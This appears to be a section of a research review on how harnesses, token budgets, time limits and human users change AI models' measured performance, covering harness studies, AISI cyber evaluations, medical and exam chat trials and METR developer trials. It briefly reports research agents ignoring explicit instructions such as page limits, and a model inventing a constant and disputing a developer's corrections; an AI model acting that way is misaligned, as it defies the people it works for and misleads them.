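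In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve a harness over ten rounds. The harness started with one command-line tool. In each round, the agent studied the failures and edited the harness, and the system undid edits that had not worked. GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then added each new part to the original harness by itself.

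| Part added | What it contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original harness | 69.7% |
| Long-term memory | Twelve lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong | 75.3% |
| Tools | A command-line tool that also displays hints from nearby files | 73.0% |
| Middleware | Code between the model and its tools that forces a check before finishing | 71.9% |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% |
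| All four | The finished harness | 77.0% |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but all four parts together gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overlap, because the memory, the middleware and the prompt all make the agent recheck its work, which uses up time on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the finished harness 53.3%.

The evidence that the system prompt lowered the score is weak, and it is safer to conclude that the prompt did not help. The 2.3-point drop is about two tasks out of 89. If identical reruns disagree on 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found on hard coding problems, the difference between two single runs on 89 tasks has a standard deviation of almost 4 points. Lin and colleagues ran each task at least twice, which reduces the noise but leaves it larger than the drop.

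The gains may be largely specific to Terminal-Bench, because the agent learned from the same 89 tasks that were used to measure them. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original, though it used 12% fewer tokens. Models from three other families gained 5 to 10 points with the finished harness, so the improvements are not specific to GPT-5.4, but those models were also tested on the original 89 tasks.

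### When the harness does part of the reasoning

A harness can also contain the solution to part of a problem. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks came from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test whether a model can keep track of what different people believe, such as someone who left the room before an object was moved. The strong model received 195 questions with answers, 5% of the total, and could write any program around the weaker model, whose weights did not change.

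The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.49 to 0.91. Random guessing would score at least 0.33, because three of the benchmarks offer only two or three options. Every combination of builder model and coding product that Qian and colleagues tried produced some improvement. Most of the improvement came from sorting questions by type, handing fragile steps to ordinary code and forcing answers into the required format. Longer reasoning and additional samples contributed less.

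Some of these gains come from elicitation, as when the harness fixes the format of an answer that the model knew but the direct test marked wrong. Others come from abilities that the builder supplied, such as code that works out who saw the object move. The builders found that they could reduce the questions in one benchmark, BigToM, to rules, so a high score there reveals little about GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the remaining errors were in questions about deeply nested beliefs and about inferring people's goals from their actions, which were harder to turn into rules.

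Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, take up a more general version of this issue. They ask whether a harness can give a model computing power that it lacks, or whether training could build the same procedure into the model. Their central example is finding a route through a network of one-way links. The points in the network can stand for partial solutions to a problem, and the links for valid next steps. The argument runs as follows:

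1. The model answers only one kind of question, which is whether a direct link runs from one given point to another. This is a simple lookup.
2. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached, beginning with the starting point. It asks the model about links from those points and adds any new ones to the list.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the destination or finds nothing new. Either way, it has the correct answer.
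4. Now suppose the model has to answer the whole question in one pass. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. It can do many calculations side by side but only a fixed number one after another.
5. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything such a network can compute falls within a class of problems called TC⁰. Route finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most theorists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰, although no one has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every route-finding problem in one pass.

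A harness can add computing power even when each step the model performs is trivial. Training a model of the same size on records of the harness's runs cannot fully transfer that power, even if the model can write out a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. A longer chain can remove this barrier because each token the model writes gives it another pass of computation.

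On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% in a harness that called it 85 times per problem. When the same model was trained on transcripts of those runs and answered in one go, its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic test, a small model trained to write out more of its working matched and eventually outperformed the harness.

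The theorem explains how one short answer can understate what a model does in a loop. It has little bearing on the choice between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, since both already call the model repeatedly. It also doesn't set a firm limit on models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to attempt the task repeatedly. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

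That figure means only that a right answer is among the five. Someone still has to find it, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 20%. A programmer may have tests that identify the correct fix, and a computer can check a formal proof, but someone choosing between five research plans usually has no comparable check.

An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. Each attempt then has a 28% chance of acceptance (20% right and 8% wrong). With up to five attempts, the user gets a right answer 58% of the time, a wrong one 23%, and none 19%.

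The formula also applies to one task at a time, so using an average for p can be misleading. If a model has a 0.4 probability of solving each task in half of a benchmark and can never solve the other half, its average is 0.2. But its pass@5 is only 46%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it can never solve.

If every attempt must succeed, a model's score falls as the number of attempts grows. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured this on simulated scientific tasks in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. In two of the hardest areas, identifying molecules from spectra and working out which ions a sample contains, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

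### Token budgets

A larger budget can instead allow one longer run, in which the agent sees the results of earlier steps and can correct its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect on two simulated cyberattacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains required no special skill from the operator and had not levelled off at the highest budget.

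Newer models also did more with the same budget. At 10 million tokens on the 32-step attack, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22.

On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In symbols,

S(T) ≈ a + b log₂ T,

where T is the token budget and b is the gain from each doubling. If b were 3 points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens would add about 10 points, and the next 10 points would take a billion tokens. The relationship cannot hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. AISI also cautions that its samples were large enough to establish the trend but too small to fix the exact success rates.

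Retrying tasks of equal difficulty would produce a curve that flattens quickly. With a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the success rate is 67% after five attempts, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. A steady gain from every doubling of the budget suggests instead that the tasks vary widely in how many tokens they need, so each increase brings a few more within reach. AISI's results fit this explanation, with about 8% of the tasks solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needing as many as 50 million.

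The effect also appears outside cybersecurity. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. A larger budget matters most if the agent was still making progress when the old budget ran out.

Longer tasks are more likely to meet that condition. The number of tokens a model needs rises with how long the task would take a human expert, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers a model's time horizon as well as its overall score. Newer models also gain more from large budgets, so a low cap can hide some of the progress between generations.

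AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness when it estimated time horizons for cyber tasks. Without the cap, the latest models failed too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon. The cap makes the models comparable with one another, but the resulting horizons underestimate what the models can do.

### Time and memory limits

Benchmarks that run code also limit memory and time. An agent that exceeds either limit fails the task, and readers can't tell why from the score alone. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2 five times with its official limits and five times without them. Removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5–10%. The published scores for Qwen models come from runs without the limits, while other developers keep them, so the limits may explain part of the difference between a Qwen model's score and another developer's.

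A time limit can also penalise a model for thinking longer. Lin and colleagues' harness improved GPT-5.4's score by 7.3 points at the high reasoning setting but by only 2.3 points at the next setting up. They suggest that the extra reasoning pushed more attempts past the one-hour limit, at which point they counted as failures.

One remedy is to set the limits so high that they rarely matter. Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran its tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens over its full leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

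The test environment can also inflate scores. Gupta and colleagues found that the public test environments for SWE-bench Pro contained later versions of the code, including the fixes the agents were supposed to write. This raised the scores of the affected models by up to 6.9%.

### Failures that a different harness did not repair

Some weaknesses persist when the harness changes. Ríos-García and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses more than 25,000 times, across eight areas of science. In a statistical analysis of what predicted success, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance and the models' reasoning ability for 41.4%. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it.

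They also tried giving the agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. One or two steps improved results on routine tasks such as property prediction, but on harder tasks the agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. The 1.5% figure probably understates how much a harness can matter, because both harnesses were simple loops, while the models varied much more, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

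In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They introduced the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished research paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question. The study used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 4.8, in the OpenClaw harness, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, along with additional computing power and web access.

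The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- When reviews exposed a flaw in the design, they added caveats and kept the design.
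- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
- They used less than half of the money for model calls and stopped with hours left, even though the papers did not meet their own standard.
- They ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

The agents had a way to recognise a bad paper, since they sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and accepted none of the drafts in dozens of rounds. But the agents lacked a better idea to try next. A bigger budget would probably not have helped, because they left so much of theirs unused.

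To check whether OpenClaw was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the same time and budget for model calls. Nearly all the failures recurred, so a defect in OpenClaw is unlikely to have caused them, but two harnesses are too few to show that no harness would help. Ordinary code could enforce a page limit or keep an agent working until its time is up. It is much less clear how a harness could help an agent judge that a dataset is too small or that it should abandon a whole approach. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have lowered their marks, and the study covers only two research questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with improved harnesses and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

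## The model alone compared with people using it by chat

In chat mode, a person does much of the harness's work by hand. A model's score when tested alone can overstate what people get out of it if they do this work badly, or understate it if they know things the model doesn't. Several teams have given the same questions, mostly exam questions and medical cases, to a model alone and to people who could consult it.

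### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. The questions covered three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions unaided, then nine more with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the "answer-first" condition, they had to try each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat. In the "direct-to-AI" condition, they could consult the model immediately. Each correct answer earned 10 cents. Participants could not copy and paste the questions, because the study was meant to simulate users who have a question in mind.

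The model-alone baseline depended heavily on the answer format. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, so it can't work through the problem in writing. Chang and colleagues tested this format and a free-text one, in which the model received the question and its options, replied freely, and GPT-4o extracted the answer. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% with letter-only answers after seeing five examples, and 85% with free text. On average, the letter-only scores differed from users' scores by 21 points and the free-text scores by 10.

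The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for models alone are the free-text results, and those for people with a model are from the direct-to-AI condition. Different people used each model, so the table has two columns for people alone.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
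|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o raised its users' scores by about 20 points, but they still scored about 10 points below the model alone. Llama's users gained about 8 points and scored 6 points above Llama alone, mainly because Llama did so badly on the moral scenarios. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, by 9 when people went straight to the chat, and by 5 when people answered on their own first.

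Model-alone accuracy also predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly, with a correlation of about 0.45. If users had simply matched the model, the correlation would have been at least 0.88 even with chance variation. Model-alone accuracy predicted uplift even less well (a correlation of about 0.27). Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation with users' accuracy only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

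To find out where answers went wrong, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the course a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks nearly the exact question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. In more than 300 conversations, users got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo trials. Of these conversations, the model had given the user the right answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69%, the user's first real prompt did not closely restate the question. Users often asked something related but ambiguous, such as a mathematics problem with a crucial detail missing.

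Most of these losses therefore came before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject. The ban on copying the question probably made them larger. Someone with the question on screen could paste it in and get roughly the free-text result, but many real questions are not already written out.

The chats still helped far more often than they hurt. In the answer-first condition, users corrected 54% of their wrong answers after talking to the model and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

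Recruiting people is expensive, so Chang and colleagues also trained a model to simulate the user. Before training, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training on real conversations raised its correlation with the results of GPT-4o's users from 0.41 to 0.63. For Llama's users, the trained simulator reached a correlation of 0.65, but Llama's free-text score alone had a correlation of 0.61.

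### Members of the public with medical scenarios

A randomised trial led from the University of Oxford found a much larger gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues posted the study in 2025 and published it in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

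Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that models given the scenarios directly identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified the conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. They may even have been worse at identifying the conditions. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that people using search engines were right more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant advantage.

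Some of the loss came from what users told the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. Mahdi said that people tend to reveal details a few at a time, and small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported suddenly having the "worst headache ever", and the model told them to seek help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room.

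Results also suffered because users did not always take the right advice from the answers. The models often mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell them apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how much each kind of failure contributed.

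The gap between the models alone and people using them was about 60 points for naming the condition but only 12 for choosing what to do. The models were not very good at the second task, so users had less room to score below them. People may also be able to tell that a case is urgent without knowing what the illness is.

The participants acted out written cases, and people might describe real symptoms better or worse. The models also date from 2024. A newer model that asks the right follow-up questions could recover some of the missing details, but more medical knowledge would help little when the models already score 95% on their own.

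### A chain of three steps

A simple model of these losses treats a chat as a chain. The person has to ask a question that contains what the model needs, the model has to answer it correctly, and the person has to recognise the answer as right and use it. The chance of success is then

P(success) = P(ask well) × P(right answer, given a good question) × P(use it, given a right answer).

With chances of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.7, users of a model that scores 95% on a benchmark would succeed 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 40% of the time. A perfect model would increase this only to 42%, while raising the chance of a good question from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase it to 60%.

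The Oxford trial did not measure the steps separately, but we can use the formula to estimate roughly how often each might succeed. If the models answered well-posed questions correctly 95% of the time, a final score of 34.5% means that the other two chances multiply to about 0.36, for example if people asked well 60% of the time and used the right answer 60% of the time.

The formula leaves out the person's own knowledge. Suppose the person still finds the answer unaided with probability r when the chain fails. The success rate becomes 0.40 + 0.60r, or 58% if r is 0.3. But a wrong answer from the model can lower r by leading someone to abandon a correct view.

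It also treats the chat as a single exchange, although a second question can make up for a poor first one. ChatBench included questions that the models almost never got right alone but that some users answered correctly. In about 10% of those conversations, the model moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one as the chat went on.

The three steps are also not independent. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students were better at judging whether AI answers were correct when the prompt was well specified. A vague question can therefore produce a worse answer and also make that answer harder to judge. The study also found that training helps. Students who had attended a workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts suggested to them, compared with 66.7% for students who had not, and more often asked follow-up questions after accepting one.

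### Physicians and changes to the workflow

In an early trial, physicians gained almost nothing from using a model that outscored them, even though they should be better than the public at describing a case and judging a diagnosis. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 physicians in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

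The median score was 76% for people using GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The researchers refined the prompt for the model-alone runs and supplied the full text of each case, while the physicians received no such prompt. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave credit for thorough written arguments and the physicians had limited time. Two plausible reasons why the physicians did not benefit are that they wrote poor prompts and that they dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested neither, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

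The result did not hold for every kind of medical reasoning, even with the same model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

Goh's trial is now mainly of historical interest because later trials changed how physicians used the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 that followed special instructions. The model analysed the case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case, which largely removed the need to write a good prompt. One group saw the model's analysis before forming their own opinions, while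 the other answered first and then pasted in their answers with the case.

Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The paper gives two scores for the model alone, 87% and 90%. The new workflow closed most of the gap between conventional resources and the model alone when the AI went first, and about half of it when the AI went second. Neither group did significantly worse than the model alone, but the model's score is based on only 30 responses. The trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points between the two workflows.

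The workflow may not account for all of the improvement. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second, so that group's gain includes any benefit from reviewing the case a second time. Participants also had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues report that only 8% had never used it, while 32% in the earlier trial were first-time users.

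Putting the AI second also made its opinion less independent, and so less likely to catch a mistake. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but it did not do so reliably. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. After the AI's input, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

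Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, came closer to isolating the last step, how people use the model's answer. They gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, complex cases and asked for up to three diagnoses. Those in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. They wrote no prompts, so poor prompting could not reduce their accuracy.

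Physicians' answers included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so using AI closed about half the gap between unaided physicians and the model. In 178 cases, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the physician corrected the answer in only 85 (48%). Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

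The AI group's accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it, but that increase overstates the benefit. The group's initial accuracy was well below the control group's 37.2%, perhaps because participants knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the randomised groups is a better estimate, though it may still be larger than the gain in ordinary practice because the control group had no other references to consult.

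Training may help with this last step too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians took a course in using AI and then scored 71.4% with a model, against 42.6% without one. Pooling the medical trials does not yet give a firm average. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the only two studies it could pool on overall diagnostic and management scores. The average gain was 4.9 points, but the predicted range for a new study was from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain.

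Better decisions also may not lead to measurably better outcomes. In a large primary care trial, an AI support tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### When the person adds something

People with AI often do better than people without it but worse than the AI alone, a pattern that predates most of the chat trials. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better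 (g = −0.23).

The second average covers opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Later work also found that a model alone outscored novices using it on biology questions. Results also depended on the task. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options, but slightly better on tasks such as writing (g = 0.19). That gain rests on 34 results and is not statistically significant by itself, though the difference between the two kinds of task is.

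Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the split. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to trust would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. People with the AI came close to that limit on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong, although they cannot confirm this from their data.

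The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback experimentally. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out whether it was right, so everyday use could resemble the experiments without feedback.

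People can also add information that the model lacks. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. For each query, the software found the five passages that best matched it and passed them to a Llama model, which wrote the answer. In the model-alone test, the software received each question once, in its original wording. If it retrieved the wrong passages, the model had little relevant text to use. People could rephrase the question or look in the manual themselves.

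People with the assistant significantly outscored the model alone at all three sizes tested (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters). The study had no group with only the manual, so it didn't measure how much the assistant helped. Still, the results show that a model-alone score can understate what a person and a model achieve together, at least when the person can check the source and the model gets only one try.

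## Trials of software developers and AI researchers

The people in the exam and medical studies worked on written questions for minutes at a time. Software developers work on real problems for hours, and they can decide how much of each one to hand to a model. METR ran three experiments on this kind of work between early 2025 and November 2026. During that time, many developers moved from paired mode to giving whole tasks to agents. METR had designed its first trial around the time a person spends on each task, and it could no longer trust the results when it repeated that design with people who used agents.

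### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, each had worked on the project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

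1. Each developer listed real pieces of work for the project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, sent it to the project's reviewers, made the changes they asked for, and reported the time spent before and after review.

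The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both without more work getting done, for instance when someone splits one change into three.

On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of having access to AI. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The agent could edit files and run commands, but developers typically watched and corrected it as it worked. On the other tasks, they could still use search engines.

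Becker and colleagues defined the effect as the change in average time:

D = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A negative D means that the work went faster with AI. Tasks differ so much in length that a plain comparison of averages would be very noisy, so the researchers used a regression that adjusts for how long the developer expected each task to take. In simplified form,

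ln T = a + b ln F + cA + u,

where T is the time the task took, F is the forecast, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and u is everything the forecast missed. The effect is then D = exp(c) − 1.

AI increased the time developers took to complete tasks by an estimated 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also offered experts money for accurate predictions, and those in economics had forecast a cut of 39% and those in machine learning a cut of 38%.

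Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI also made programmers faster, by 21% and 56% on set coding tasks. The second task was to write a very basic web server that had to pass tests the programmer could see. Models' training data probably included many such servers, and a programmer new to the task has no prior knowledge that would give them an advantage over the model. The METR trial tested nearly the reverse situation, in which people worked on a large, old codebase and had far more knowledge of it than the model had.

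### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. Part of this evidence came from screen recordings. The researchers labelled 143 hours of them, 29% of the developers' total time, in steps of about ten seconds.

One participant, Domenic Denicola, published his own account. He maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he completed 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. He mostly complained about how badly the models worked within existing code. When he asked Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests, it did not follow conventions evident in neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his prompt. It also got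 stuck in loops over formatting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly made up a constant that is not in the web standards. It did so because older standards had similar constants, and its replies disputed his corrections.

He notes that few of these faults would matter on a new or throwaway project. That fits the explanations he takes from the METR paper: the codebases were large, the developers were experts in them, and the AI was unreliable. Later evidence also points to the standards of mature projects. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A developer who has to satisfy reviewers must find and repair the faults that would lead to rejection.

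Inexperience is a more disputed explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Denicola was new to agents, but he found Cursor's agent easy to learn and doubts that practice would have changed much. He does think that standing instructions and custom tools for jsdom could have helped, but he didn't write them because nine tasks were too few to justify the effort. A trial with short tasks and little preparation can therefore miss a benefit that comes only after weeks of adapting the harness to a project.

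Recht (2025), a machine-learning researcher, also argues, on statistical grounds, that the tasks were not independent of one another. The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that one unit's result does not depend on which treatment the other units received. Here the units are tasks, and one person does many of them. A developer who lets AI fix a bug may learn less about that part of the code, then need longer to fix the next bug there by hand, which would make AI look better than it is. Reusing a prompt refined on an earlier task also affects the later result, and a developer tired from correcting an agent may be slower on the next task.

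Becker and colleagues ran many alternative analyses, and the slowdown persisted. Those checks make it unlikely that the result came from one choice in the regression, but they reuse the same tasks, so they do not remove the dependence between tasks. The lower end of the interval is only 2%, so modest extra uncertainty would widen the interval to include zero. The trial is much stronger evidence against the 20–40% time savings people expected than for a slowdown of any particular size.

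The researchers warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. It is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, because the models are almost two years old and developers now use them differently.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterward, with weeks of experience, they still estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand, they thought they had spent 80 minutes with AI when they had actually spent 119. They therefore underestimated how long AI-assisted work took, relative to work by hand, by a factor of about 1.5.

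Part of the reason must be that nobody does the same task both ways, and comparisons between different tasks are extremely noisy. One of Denicola's AI-allowed tasks took 4 hours and 7 minutes when he had expected 30 minutes, and another of his tasks took 6 minutes when he had expected 20. If actual times typically miss the forecast by a factor of two in either direction, chance alone would move the ratio between the groups by about 37% (one standard deviation) for someone with nine tasks in one group and ten in the other, and by about 9% with 246 tasks. A developer in the trial could not reliably have noticed a 19% effect, even by keeping careful records.

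Noise explains why people could be wrong, but not why they erred in the same direction. Denicola found that AI made repetitive work more engaging, because getting the agent to do everything became a sort of game, but he thinks the work went no faster. He also writes that the screen recording kept him from getting distracted. If AI normally helps people start or stick with dull tasks, a trial that records their screens could miss that benefit, because knowing that someone may be watching keeps them working with or without AI.

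People report much larger gains from newer tools. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work people or their teams got done. The median reported gains were threefold in speed and between 1.4 and 2 times in value. The first trial is a reason to distrust such reports, but it can't be used to correct them. Dividing the reported speed gain by the 1.5-fold error found in that trial would reduce it to about twofold, but the error came from 16 people using early-2025 tools in paired mode and may be larger or smaller now.

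### The second trial

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 to find out how the effect was changing. As before, developers chose their own tasks and METR assigned each one to AI or no AI. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Many developers had by then started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

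The table compares the results. The last column converts the change in time into speed, so that 1.22 means 22% more work per hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speed with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

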